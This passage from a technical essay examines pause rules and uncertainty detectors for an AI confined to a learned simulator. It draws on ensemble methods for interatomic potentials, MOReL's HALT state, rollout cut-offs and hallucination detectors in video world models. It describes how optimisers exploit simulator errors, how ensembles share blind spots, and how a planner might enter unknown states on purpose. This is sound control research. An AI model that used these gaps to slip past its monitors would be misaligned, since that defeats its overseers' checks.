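The review also concludes that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most, far from the training data. Some of the clearest evidence comes from work on carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which compared four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 models. Depending on the ensemble, the models differed in their training data, their random starting weights, which parts of the network were switched off, or when in training they were saved. On atomic arrangements like those in the training data, the four kinds performed about equally well.

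The researchers then stretched and compressed three forms of carbon by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with DFT. For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the normal spacing, but further away the errors often grew faster than the disagreement. The predictions for diamond were worse, and most of the DFT values lay outside the predicted range. When the researchers stretched the diamond, its predicted energy levelled off when it should have risen, yet the disagreement stayed low.

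The models' training set had 759 diamond structures, but the arrangements of atoms in the stretched and compressed crystals barely overlapped with them. A pause rule that checked only whether the training set included diamond would have let the simulation continue. The uncertainty ranges in this test were one standard deviation wide and the researchers hadn't calibrated them, so some misses were to be expected. Wider ranges would have caught more of the errors, but the study also found cases where the uncertainty stayed flat or even fell as the error grew, which wider ranges wouldn't fix.

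Ensembles do better in other tests. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, trained ensembles on a drug-like molecule at 300 kelvin and tested them at 1,200 kelvin, where it bends and twists much more. They found no case of a large force error when disagreement among the ensemble members was low. Disagreement tracked energy errors less closely, with a correlation of 0.37 at best across ten small organic molecules, so a rule for pausing based on energies would have worked much worse than one based on forces.

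Beck and colleagues also tried the method on a foundation model, a force field that other researchers had trained on materials from across the periodic table. Here they did find occasional large errors with low disagreement. They think the most likely reason is that some test structures resembled training structures, so all the models made similar predictions. Similarly, when they left one molecule out of the training data, disagreement was very low for some of its atoms, apparently because their immediate surroundings resembled those in other molecules. Drugs A and B in the simulated room pose the same problem, since only their combination is new to the simulator.

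One remedy is to keep checking the disagreement against real errors. Bidoggia, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *AiiDA-TrainsPot*, also worked on carbon, and found that raw disagreement overstated the errors in forces and understated those in energies. Their program compares disagreement with real error after each round of DFT and adjusts the threshold to match. With this correction, false alarms and missed failures were rare, especially for forces. That seems to conflict with the results on diamond, but they measured this on structures that their own program had generated and labelled. Recalibration probably works well for kinds of state that someone has already checked, but less well for the first state of a new kind.

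Uncertainty estimates have had mixed results on new kinds of state. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* tested them on seven collections of molecules attached to surfaces, without using any data from those collections. The highest correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.76. But for one ensemble method with the smaller of two training sets, the correlation was negative in four of the seven collections, so a pause rule would have tended to stop for the better predictions and let the worse ones through. With a larger training set and a better force field, it was negative in one. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a stronger result from a test on defects in metals, where disagreement among six foundation models had a correlation of 0.88 with errors in energy. Whether an ensemble can be trusted therefore seems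 to depend on the material and the quantity being predicted, and has to be tested in each case.

### States that a run never reaches

A pause rule can check only the states that occur in a run. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of 112 materials in which the force fields had very small errors on test data, yet about 9% of the materials showed qualitatively wrong behaviour in rare events. In copper iodide, for example, the atoms should sometimes settle into a defect, but the force field did not reproduce the stability of this state. A pause rule can miss this kind of error because simulated atoms are unlikely to stay in a state that the force field wrongly makes unstable, so the program may never stop to run DFT on it.

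One solution is to push the simulation towards states of high uncertainty. A proton in the molecule acetylacetone never jumped from one oxygen atom to the other in an ordinary half-nanosecond run at 350 kelvin, but it jumped 90 times with this push. Operators could do the same in a simulated world to find some of the simulator's gaps before they let an AI into it.

The data from pauses also give a skewed picture of the simulator because they come from the most unusual moments of a run. The error measured on them doesn't represent the error on ordinary steps, and a simulator trained mainly on them can get worse at ordinary cases. The review mentions at least one study in which training data chosen at random worked better than the most uncertain cases.

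### From atoms to a confined AI

The atomic simulations show that the loop works. A program can stop at a doubtful step, get the missing fact, learn from it and continue, and after an early burst of pauses it may run for a long time without another. Sometimes only part of the simulated world needs the quantum calculation. *Micron-scale heterogeneous catalysis with Bayesian force fields from first principles* (Johansson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of hydrogen on platinum that reached half a trillion atoms. Nobody could run DFT on a system that large, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. But the program can compute an uncertainty for each atom, which shows where its predictions are doubtful. In a different study of tungsten, described in the review, researchers cut neighbourhoods of about 100 atoms out of a crystal of several thousand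 and ran DFT on those alone. Likewise, if a simulated patient takes an unfamiliar drug, a chemist may need to test only the drug and one enzyme.

The answers would be much harder to get, though. A simulated crystal is a list of atoms and their positions, so DFT can start from exactly the state in which the run stopped. Nobody can rebuild a simulated liver that precisely, so an experiment will always test a slightly different state from the one in which the simulator paused. Experiments will also be slower. At a minute each, 100 DFT calculations take less than two hours, while 100 week-long experiments done one after another would take almost two years. FLARE needed nearly that many calculations to simulate 32 identical atoms for 10 picoseconds. The operators of a confined AI would have to train the simulator on existing data before the AI starts, to avoid most of the early burst of pauses.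 Asking people would be quicker than doing experiments, but people can answer only so many questions, and sometimes they don't know the answer.

FLARE also treats DFT as the truth, but DFT is an approximation, and a force field trained on it inherits its errors without triggering a pause. Chepkasov and colleagues give an example in which researchers reduced the errors in titanium's predicted stiffness from between 6% and 24% to below 3% by adding laboratory measurements of the metal to the training data. A simulated world for an AI would also inherit undetected errors if its operators settled doubtful steps with a more exact calculation instead of an experiment.

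We can't learn anything from these programs about the other uses of a pause, inspecting the run and abandoning it. Every pause in FLARE ends in a harmless calculation, and nobody has to decide whether a molecule looks like a nerve agent or is safe to make.

The most important difference is that atoms only move where the forces push them, while an AI may be searching for the best outcome. If the force field is wrong, the atoms will often drift into odd arrangements, which tends to raise the uncertainty and stop the run. An AI that searches for the best treatment can drift towards the simulator's mistakes, as the molecule designer REINVENT4 did. Suppose one prediction in 10,000 is badly wrong and the pause rule misses it. A crystal simulation may never reach that prediction, or may pass through it without much harm. An AI that compares 10,000 treatments could easily choose the one with the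 wrong prediction.

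## Planning in a learned simulator that ends at unknown states

An AI that searches for high scores can drift towards options that score well only because its simulator is wrong about them, as REINVENT4 did. Machine-learning researchers call this model exploitation. One of their remedies is to end a simulated run as soon as it reaches an unknown state, where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. This is close to a pause rule, except that nobody steps in when the run stops.

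### How a search finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose an AI compares 100 plans, each worth 10 points. The simulator adds a random error to each score, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The AI picks the plan with the top score, which will typically be about 35, even though the plan is worth only 10. If the AI compares 10,000 such plans, the top score rises to about 49, but the chosen plan is still worth 10.

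The errors can also hide a better plan. If one of the 100 plans were really worth 20, it would rank first only about 8% of the time.

According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), "model exploitation" became a set phrase only after 2018. The paper defines exploitation as a reversal of values, in which one plan scores higher in the model than another that is really better. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of learned simulators for robots, calls exploitation the central risk of training in them. The problem also affects simulators that generate video. *WoVR* (2026) warns that prediction errors build up over a rollout and that the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can exploit them.

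The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to keep rollouts short so that errors have less time to build up. This works for a robot learning to balance, but not for an AI planning a twelve-step synthesis or a month of treatment.

### MOReL and the HALT state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, introduced a planner that treats the unknown as a dead end. It learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out in the real world, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. The method has four steps:

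1. Train a model on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Classify each pair of state and action as known or unknown.
3. Build an altered simulator. A known pair leads wherever the model predicts. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the planner can never leave and which costs it a penalty at every step.
4. Search for the policy that scores best in the altered simulator.

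Earlier algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX also divided a world into known and unknown states, but not to keep the planner out of the unknown ones.

In the ideal version of MOReL, a state s and action a count as known only if there is a guarantee that

D(P̂, P) ≤ α

Here P̂ is the model's prediction of the next state, P is the true distribution, and D is the largest difference between the probabilities P̂ and P assign to the same event. If α is 0.05 and the model gives a robot a 10% chance of falling over, the true chance is between 5% and 15%. All other pairs are unknown, including those where the model is right but nobody can show it.

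The altered simulator then works as follows:

next state = HALT if (s, a) is unknown or s is already HALT; otherwise, a draw from P̂

reward = −κ in HALT; otherwise, the usual reward for s and a

Nobody can calculate D without knowing the real world, so the working version uses ensemble disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same recordings, starting from different random weights. A pair counts as unknown if any two networks' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold, which they based on how much the networks disagreed about the recordings.

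### What the penalty decides

Imagine a robot with three possible states: its starting position, the finish line, and a posture that never appears in the recordings. Walking always gets it to the finish line and earns 5 points. Running gets it there 80% of the time and earns 10 points, but 20% of the time the robot stumbles into the unfamiliar posture, from which every action leads to HALT. If the simulator charges the penalty κ once, running is worth

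0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × κ = 8 − 0.2κ

The planner risks running when the penalty is below 15 and walks when it is above 15. Running is worth 6 points with a penalty of 10, but only 4 with a penalty of 20.

Neither penalty is based on knowledge of the posture. If a real robot would regain its balance and finish for the full 10 points, running is always worth 10, and the planner has lost 5 points because of the higher penalty. If the robot would break and lose 100 points, running is worth −12, and the lower penalty was far too low. Under a pause rule, the operators could put a real robot in that posture to see whether it recovers or breaks.

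A low penalty can also lead the planner to seek out unknown states. Suppose it reaches a known state from which every known continuation loses 30 points, while HALT loses only 20. The best plan is then to enter an unknown state on purpose, so a confined AI would trigger a pause to avoid a worse score. The penalty therefore has to be at least as bad as the worst outcome the AI could otherwise get, and MOReL's theory assumes that it is.

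### What the guarantee assumes

With a penalty that large, Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's score in the altered simulator can exceed its real score by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors about the starting state. R is the largest possible reward or cost at each step. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later.

This holds for every policy, including one an optimiser picked for its high score. The 100 plans had no such protection. But the limit is useful only if α is tiny. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, a policy's total score lies between −100 and 100. With an α of 0.001, the limit on how much the simulator can overrate a policy is about 20 points. An error of one percentage point per step (an α of 0.01) raises the limit to 198 points, which is almost the entire range and so guarantees practically nothing.

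The proof also assumes that the detector is right about every state-action pair it labels as known. Ensemble disagreement can't guarantee that, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the program that Kidambi and colleagues tested.

A related result puts an upper limit on how much the planner can lose by avoiding unknown states. The limit depends on how soon the best possible policy would have entered one. With the same numbers, the loss could be as much as 181 points if that happens at step 10, but only about 1 point if it happens at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better, which is a good argument for pausing to do experiments.

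### MOReL on simulated robots

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". The physics program MuJoCo served as the real environment, so they could measure any policy's true score. They used five sets of recordings for each robot, each equivalent to a million steps. MOReL had the best average score in 12 of the 20 cases, and the next-best method in 5. On another benchmark, D4RL, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 and the runner-up 54.9.

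A smaller experiment with the hopper is more useful for judging a pause rule, because it varied the threshold:

| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recordings | Score in the simulator | Score in the physics program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No stopping rule | 3,656 | 2,810 |

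Without a stopping rule, the planner got its highest score in the simulator, but that score was 30% above the policy's true score, a case of model exploitation. At the strictest threshold, the simulator score was below the policy's true score, and the policy was also worse because the rule had closed off states that the robot could have used. An intermediate threshold gave the best true score.

These runs ended at an unknown state without a penalty. That was enough because the hopper earns points for moving forward, so stopping early means missing points it could have earned. Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty mattered little on tasks of this kind, but did not settle how much it would matter on others.

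The quality of the recordings strongly affected the results. The ant scored 3,663 when the planner learned from recordings of a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 when it learned from recordings of random movements.

Kidambi and colleagues chose settings by running policies in the physics program and seeing how well they did. The operators of a confined AI can't choose a threshold this way, because they would have to carry out the AI's plans in the real world, which they are trying to avoid. They could tune it on a harmless task instead, but the right threshold for that task might be wrong for drug design.

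### Cutting rollouts short

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, a method for robots that can keep practising in the real environment. The program repeats a cycle of real practice, retraining seven networks on the results, and simulating short rollouts from states the robot has visited. Simulated steps make up 95% of the data the policy learns from. If the networks disagree too much about a step, the program discards it and ends the rollout. There is no penalty for reaching such a step, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid it.

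MACURA sets its threshold automatically, apart from one factor that the researchers choose for each task. Each rollout starts from a state in the training data, so the uncertainty at the first step shows what is normal for familiar situations. The program takes the 95th percentile of these first-step uncertainties, averages it over all rounds so far, and multiplies it by the chosen factor. In the humanoid test, the threshold started high and fell as training went on, whereas FLARE's rose when the aluminium melted. Learning became unstable when the researchers held the threshold constant. Too large a factor led to model exploitation and unstable learning. Too small a factor also made learning unstable, probably because the policy then learned from too narrow a range of situations.

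MACURA learned substantially faster than two earlier methods of the same type on most of the robots, and it often outperformed a method that used no simulator. But its rollouts never exceed 10 steps, because errors below the threshold still accumulate.

How disagreement is measured matters. MACURA compares every pair of networks, while an earlier method compared a randomly chosen network with a blend of the others. Frauenknecht and colleagues tried both measures on the same seven networks, trained to predict a swinging pendulum. The older measure showed low uncertainty near the upright balance point, even though the predictions there were poor and contained enough information to reveal the problem. When they used this measure in MACURA, learning failed.

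A later method, Infoprop, allows much longer rollouts. Simulations with an ensemble usually pick one network at random for each step and draw the next state from its prediction. Switching between networks adds variation that the real world doesn't have. For example, five networks might predict a robot's height as 0.96, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 metres, each with a correct estimate of 1 centimetre of random variation. Picking a network at random makes the simulated height vary by 3 centimetres, and the next step starts from that distorted state.

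*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop, which separates the inherent randomness from the model uncertainty and removes most of the effect of the model uncertainty. In the example, it would simulate heights that vary by about 1 centimetre around 1.00. It also measures how much information the model's error destroys at each step, that is, how unsure we remain about what the real robot would have done.

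A rollout ends if a single step loses more information than 99% of predictions on the real data do, or if the total loss exceeds 100 times that of a very precise step. A rollout could therefore last 100 very precise steps, but only 20 steps that each lose five times as much. A pause rule for a long synthesis would need a similar running total.

In a test on the hopper, Infoprop's rollouts lasted up to 100 steps, and its simulated states matched the real ones much better than MACURA's. Infoprop's policies did as well as MACURA's or better on several robots, although learning was unstable on a humanoid. The main weakness is the assumption that the networks are right on average. If the real height in the example were 0.80 metres, Infoprop would still simulate heights around 1.00, and neither stopping rule would measure the 20-centimetre error.

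### Ending rollouts that leave the data

A more recent method stops when a step doesn't resemble the recordings closely enough. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to give each step an "energy", which is low for steps like those in the recordings and high for others. They also trained the networks on fake steps that closely resemble real ones, because random fakes would be too easy to tell apart from real steps. The program makes each of these fakes by compressing a real next state into a few numbers, changing them slightly and expanding the result into a full state.

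To simulate a step, the program searches for the next state s′ with the lowest energy E. The rollout ends if

min E(s, a, s′) > δ

where δ is the threshold. In other words, it stops when even the most plausible next state looks wrong. Fang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to planning with MOReL's HALT state, but with a reward of zero there instead of a penalty.

In a test with one of the robots, energy correlated with the actual prediction error at 0.79. That is encouraging, but the unfamiliar states in the test were familiar ones with noise added, and an optimiser might find others that are harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

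The method averaged 80.8 on D4RL, barely ahead of the next best at 80.0. These scores aren't comparable with MOReL's 64.4, since MOPO averages 36.6 in MOReL's table and 70.3 in this one. The method's rollouts were at most 5 steps long.

Fang and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed. Besides ending rollouts, the full version penalizes an action by lowering its value when the five models disagree about its long-term value. This version scored 92.2, averaged over three robots. The score fell to 85.5 without the stopping rule. It fell further, to 63.4, when they kept the rule but removed the penalty, because the policy still exploited errors in doubtful states that the rule let through.

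This result counts against relying on a pause rule alone, which would correspond to the version that scored 63.4. Operators could apply the same remedy by reducing the AI's score when it relies on doubtful predictions, even if the doubt is too small to trigger a pause.

### When every model makes the same mistake

All of these methods use ensemble disagreement somewhere, and the tests on diamond showed that models can agree on a wrong answer. Models can also disagree widely when their average is exactly right, as when three models predict yields of 0, 10 and 20% for a reaction whose true yield is 10%.

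In general, the error of model j can be written as

c + uⱼ

where c is the part that all the models share and uⱼ is the model's own part. Disagreement compares the models with their average, so c cancels out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument about panels of AI judges. It concludes that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. For a simulated world, the natural outside reference is an experiment, but a pause rule based on disagreement won't ask for one when the models agree.

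Some errors are shared across an ensemble because its models are all of the same type. Fang and colleagues built a toy world in which the next state jumps abruptly as the current state or action changes. An ordinary neural network smoothed over the jump and predicted in-between states that never occur. Other networks of the same type would probably do the same, so an ensemble of them could all predict the same impossible state.

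Models in an ensemble can also share most of their parameters. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a simulator for a four-legged robot in which each of the five models shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Even one step ahead, typical errors were about 13 times larger than the models' disagreement implied (174 times in squared error). Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated over 100 steps, but still far too confident.

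*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied the same kind of simulator and found that disagreement between the models correctly ranked predictions by error. This is enough for a pause rule if someone sets the threshold using measured errors, but not for a penalty, which also depends on how large the error is. The study covered one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so we don't know how much the overconfidence would harm a planner.

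A ranking that is right on average may still fail when a planner searches for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose that 100 plans are worth 10 points each, and the simulator scores 80 of them correctly but overrates 20 by 30 points. A detector catches 19 of the 20, a 95% success rate. Only one of the remaining 81 plans is overrated, but the planner will choose it because it scores 40 and the others score 10. Checks for missed failures must therefore include the plans that the AI picks.

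### From HALT to a pause with people

MOReL's HALT state was not meant to bring in a person, and these methods would produce far too many stops for people to handle. MACURA simulates up to 400 rollouts in each round. If its factor is 1, about 5% of them stop at the first step, so people would face up to about 20 stops per round even before counting those at later steps. Most of these stops don't matter, because they happen on plans the AI would never choose. Operators could wait until the search has finished and examine only the unknown states on the most promising plans.

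A bigger difference is that HALT trains the planner to avoid unknown states. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied the strength of this effect by giving planners the wrong rewards. They trained a hopper with rewards that were all zero, random, or the reverse of the true ones. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and they kept the hopper upright for longer.

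This happens because the planner avoids leaving the data, and the data often reflect sensible behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid that contains a key and some lava. The recordings end early whenever the agent touches the lava, but continue when it reaches the key. A planner that tries to stay within the recordings for as long as possible heads for the key, whatever its rewards are. Li and colleagues proved that MOReL has the same tendency to stay within the data. Good scores on these benchmarks may therefore be partly due to the recordings, so they are weaker evidence that a planner can resist model exploitation while pursuing an ambitious goal.

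This tendency is partly good for safety, because even an AI with a badly specified goal would avoid situations that the simulator doesn't cover. But that helps only if the situations it does cover are safe. A simulator trained on published toxicology may predict the effects of a nerve agent very accurately, and then an AI designing a nerve agent would never reach HALT.

An artificial scientist, however, would sometimes have to seek out the unknown. COPlanner, a method by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, uses uncertainty in both ways. It scores a possible course of action as

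total reward + α × total uncertainty

α is negative when the program plans in the simulator, so it avoids uncertain states. In the real environment, α is positive, so the program seeks out states that are promising but poorly understood, then retrains the simulator on what happens. Adding COPlanner to existing methods nearly doubled how efficiently they learned from acting in the real environment.

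Of these methods, this one comes closest to doing an experiment and resuming, but the program chooses and runs the experiments itself. It also gets a bonus for actions whose results it can't predict. That is tolerable when the program controls a simulated hopper, but it would be reckless for an AI mixing chemicals. A safer version would use the same calculation to propose experiments, and a chemist would decide which ones to do.

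## Detecting errors in learned video worlds

MOReL and the methods that followed it plan in simulators that predict a short list of numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints. A simulated laboratory would also need cloth, liquids and cluttered benches, and nobody can write out the physics of all these by hand. A learned video world avoids this problem because it is a world model trained on recordings. It takes a starting picture and a series of actions and generates video of what happens next.

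The video keeps looking good after it has gone wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of these models the starting pictures and actions from real robot runs, then compared the videos with what actually happened. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit while the video shows a successful grasp. An AI confined to that video would carry on as if it were holding the fruit. The study also found that a model can reproduce the arm's movement accurately and still get the result wrong, and that doing well over short stretches doesn't guarantee doing well over long ones.

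Researchers call it hallucination when a model predicts a state that looks plausible but could not follow in the world it is modelling. Detecting hallucination through ensemble disagreement takes a lot of compute, because video models often have billions of parameters and an ensemble needs several of them. Several groups have therefore looked for warning signs that take less compute to check.

### How a video world goes wrong

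*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) introduces a dataset for studying where these models fail. It has 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games, with the action taken at every step. Some recordings come from expert programs and others from people at keyboards, and many contain random or deliberately corrupted actions. All the tasks run in ordinary hand-written simulators, so the researchers could always check what should have happened. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

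The model's encoder compresses each frame into a code of 4,096 numbers. A second network predicts the next code from the recent codes and the action, and a decoder turns the predicted code back into a picture. Hansen and Wang describe a different failure for each of these three parts.

In perceptual hallucination, the model gets the scene wrong before it has predicted anything. When given a maze it had never seen, the model could redraw it with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. Every later prediction is based on the wrong walls.

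Sometimes the video model ignores the AI's action, a failure that Hansen and Wang call action-marginalized hallucination. They test for it by shuffling the actions among recordings. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, the model is hardly using the actions. In a simulated hospital, such a model might show the patient recovering no matter which drug the AI gave.

The remaining failure is scene divergence, in which an impossible event happens partway through a rollout. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang find this most often in states that the recordings cover poorly.

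### Warning signals inside the model

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no error labels and no extra training. One checks whether a predicted code ẑ survives being turned into a picture and back:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

If the decoder draws something unlike its training data, the encoder tends to return a different code, and u_r is large.

Another signal uses the way the model makes a prediction. It starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps, with a guess x̂ at the finished code after each step. The signal measures how much the guess is still moving near the end:

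u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ‖ over the second half of the steps

The last signal repeats the prediction N times from different random noise and measures the spread around the average code z̄:

u_s = average of ‖ẑᵢ − z̄‖² over the N predictions

All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next.

The spread comes from a single model, so it can't separate model uncertainty from inherent randomness. A pause rule based on it can therefore stop the simulation when an experiment wouldn't improve the model.

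The round-trip check could also miss the redrawn maze, because a code for the wrong maze is still the code of a familiar maze and might pass the check. In practice, the check did respond to new scenes. Before any retraining, the model's adjusted signal averaged about 3.9 on the ten unseen tasks and 1.3 on ten familiar ones.

### How well the signals track error

Hansen and Wang tested the signals on about 9,000 sequences held out of training, each 24 frames (1.6 seconds) long. They measured how much more accurate each rollout was than repeating the last real frame. All three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with this measure in the expected direction, meaning that stronger warnings tended to accompany worse rollouts.

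They also measured detection with AUROC, the ranking score Grünefeld and colleagues used to judge their monitor, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 at detecting ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 at detecting scene divergence. However, these figures use scores aggregated by task, so they show that the signals can pick out tasks the model handles badly, which is easier than picking out a single bad step in an otherwise good run.

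The amount of motion alone scored 0.927 for scene divergence, almost as high as the best signal. This is probably because the researchers count a scene as divergent if the model does no better than a repeated frame, which is hard to beat when little is moving. The signals are divided by motion, so they contain the same information. The correlation of 0.80 uses the same comparison and may also be inflated. For ignored actions, motion alone scored 0.803, and the signals improve on it by more than they do for scene divergence.

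Hansen and Wang argue that gaps in the training data cause most hallucination. The number of training frames for a task predicted either failure barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.596 and 0.534, so operators can't judge a simulator by how much video it was trained on. This result is consistent with Hansen and Wang's argument, because a thousand nearly identical frames leave the same gaps as ten.

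Rebalancing the data helped a little. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26% of all frames, while the 20 with the fewest made up 0.7%. When the researchers continued training with every task sampled equally often, the model responded more to actions and its rollouts became more accurate.

### Repairing the gaps with 50 recordings

The ten unseen tasks are a small-scale version of pausing a simulation, running an experiment and resuming. At first, the squared error of the model's rollouts was about 18 times that of repeating the last frame. A planner using the model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.118 for random actions.

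The researchers then collected 50 new recordings for each task and retrained the model on them, along with new recordings of ten familiar tasks. In one version, the program tried possible actions in its video world, chose those with the highest round-trip warning, and carried them out in the hand-written simulator. After retraining, the error fell to about half the error from repeating a frame, and the planner's score rose to 0.325.

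Hansen and Wang point out that this is about 90% of the 0.362 that the planner reached with recordings from experts or people. But the improvement over the starting score of 0.276 is only 57% as large as the improvement with those recordings. The scores come from three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

The score depended heavily on the choice of experiment. Fifty recordings of random actions lowered it from 0.276 to 0.228, and 50 of doing nothing lowered it to 0.163. Operators who resume a run after entering whatever data is easiest to collect may make the simulator less useful than it was before the pause.

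The choice of which parts of the model to retrain also mattered. With the recordings of random actions, retraining only the network that predicts the next code left the error at about 13 times that of a repeated frame. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well reduced it to about half that of a repeated frame. Learning how a maze behaves helps little if the model still draws the walls incorrectly. An encoder trained on far more varied video could prevent much of this problem. The best ready-made encoder the researchers tried redrew the unseen tasks as accurately as the familiar ones.

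Fifty recordings of a computer game cost almost nothing, unlike 50 laboratory experiments. Hansen and Wang caution that their results, which come from simulated tasks and a fairly small model, may not hold for larger models or real robots with noisy sensors.

### Detectors that need other kinds of data

Other detectors use a separate network to judge the video. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains one to produce a confidence map for every frame. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one to give each short clip a single hallucination score. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains one only on real events and measures how far a prediction departs from them.

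| Detector | Data needed to train it | Where its designers tested it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals of Hansen and Wang | None beyond the world model's own | 200 simulated tasks | 0.87 to 0.94, by task |
| Confidence maps of Mei and colleagues | Real video of what followed each action | Recordings of two kinds of robot arm, plus 50 real runs in altered scenes | Reported calibration and correlation with error |
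| Hallucination score of Chen and colleagues | Recorded video of what followed, scored by software | 50 clips of simulated robot tasks, labelled by people | 0.94 |
| MEND, by Alrasheed and colleagues | Recordings of real events, without error labels | Two simulated navigation tasks | 0.80 and 0.69 |

The AUROCs aren't comparable, because each team used a different definition of a bad prediction.

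Confidence maps show where the error is. In one of Mei and colleagues' videos, a green object appears from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the map marks it as doubtful. A pause rule could therefore ignore a blurry wall but stop when the AI is handling a doubtful object.

To train the maps, the researchers compared generated video with what happened and labelled each small patch as accurate or inaccurate. The network learned to predict the chance that a patch is accurate. They then tested it with a real robot in scenes with strange objects, coloured lighting, extra clutter, new targets or something attached to the gripper. Over 50 runs, the network's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. This is encouraging for unfamiliar scenes, although the theoretical guarantee covers only scenes like those in the training data.

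Well-calibrated maps may still fail to separate good patches from bad ones. Confidence correlated only weakly with error, at −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for a more flexible one. Another version tended to be more confident where errors were larger, because large errors, which are the most important for a pause rule to catch, were so rare in training that it hadn't learned to recognise them.

Chen and colleagues also start from recorded outcomes. Their world model generates eight frames at a time, and software compares these with the recorded frames for content, depth and motion. It also rates the picture quality. The network learns to predict a hallucination score, which is one minus the average of these four results. After training, the network can predict the score without seeing the real outcome.

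The network detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.94 (95% range 0.86 to 0.99) when checked against people's judgements of 50 clips, 18 of which contained hallucinations. Picture quality alone scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing, so better-looking clips were more likely to contain hallucinations. Picture quality still makes up a quarter of the score that the network learns to predict, and leaving it out might improve the detector.

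HaWMPO uses the score to reduce a robot's reward, and the run continues:

new reward = (1 − α × H) × reward

H is the hallucination score, from 0 to 1, and α sets how much it lowers the reward. With α at 0.3, even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward, so a robot could still learn to favor it over a correctly simulated failure. Training with the score raised average success on three sets of simulated tasks to 63.7%, from 60.9% for the best earlier method tested. A real robot trained with the score succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for the earlier method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

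MEND is the most attractive option if nobody has examples of the simulator's mistakes. Alrasheed and colleagues add noise to real next states and train a network to point back towards the originals. When the network receives a prediction ẑ, it points towards more plausible states, and the warning score depends on the size of the correction:

score = ‖s(ẑ | z)‖²

Here z is the current state and s is the correction. Setting the scale of the score requires some predictions known to be correct.

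This score can miss an important kind of mistake because it measures whether ẑ could follow from z under some action, not under the action the AI chose. Patients do recover from illness, so a falsely predicted recovery could pass the test whatever drug the AI had given. Alrasheed and colleagues added a check on the action, but it scored 0.490, no better than guessing. They explain that the world model receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually fit the action.

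MEND can also edit a doubtful prediction to make it more plausible, which reduced the error by 6.4% on one task and 3% on the other. Operators who used this feature would have to apply the pause rule before the edit, because the program keeps the edited version with the lowest warning score. It could therefore remove most of the warning and leave more than 90% of the error.

### What an AUROC of 0.80 means for a pause rule

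An AUROC of 0.80 sounds respectable, but a pause rule has to work at a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose that the warning scores of good steps follow a normal curve, and those of bad steps follow a curve of the same width shifted upwards by d standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. An AUROC of 0.80 means that d is 1.19. To stop only 1% of good steps, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The share of bad steps above that threshold is

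1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.19) ≈ 0.13

So the rule catches about 13% of the bad steps and misses 87%.

Now suppose that a simulated world runs for a million steps a day and 1% of them are bad. The table shows the pauses per day at three thresholds, and adds a detector with an AUROC of 0.94:

| Share of good steps stopped | False pauses | True pauses, AUROC 0.80 | True pauses, AUROC 0.94 |
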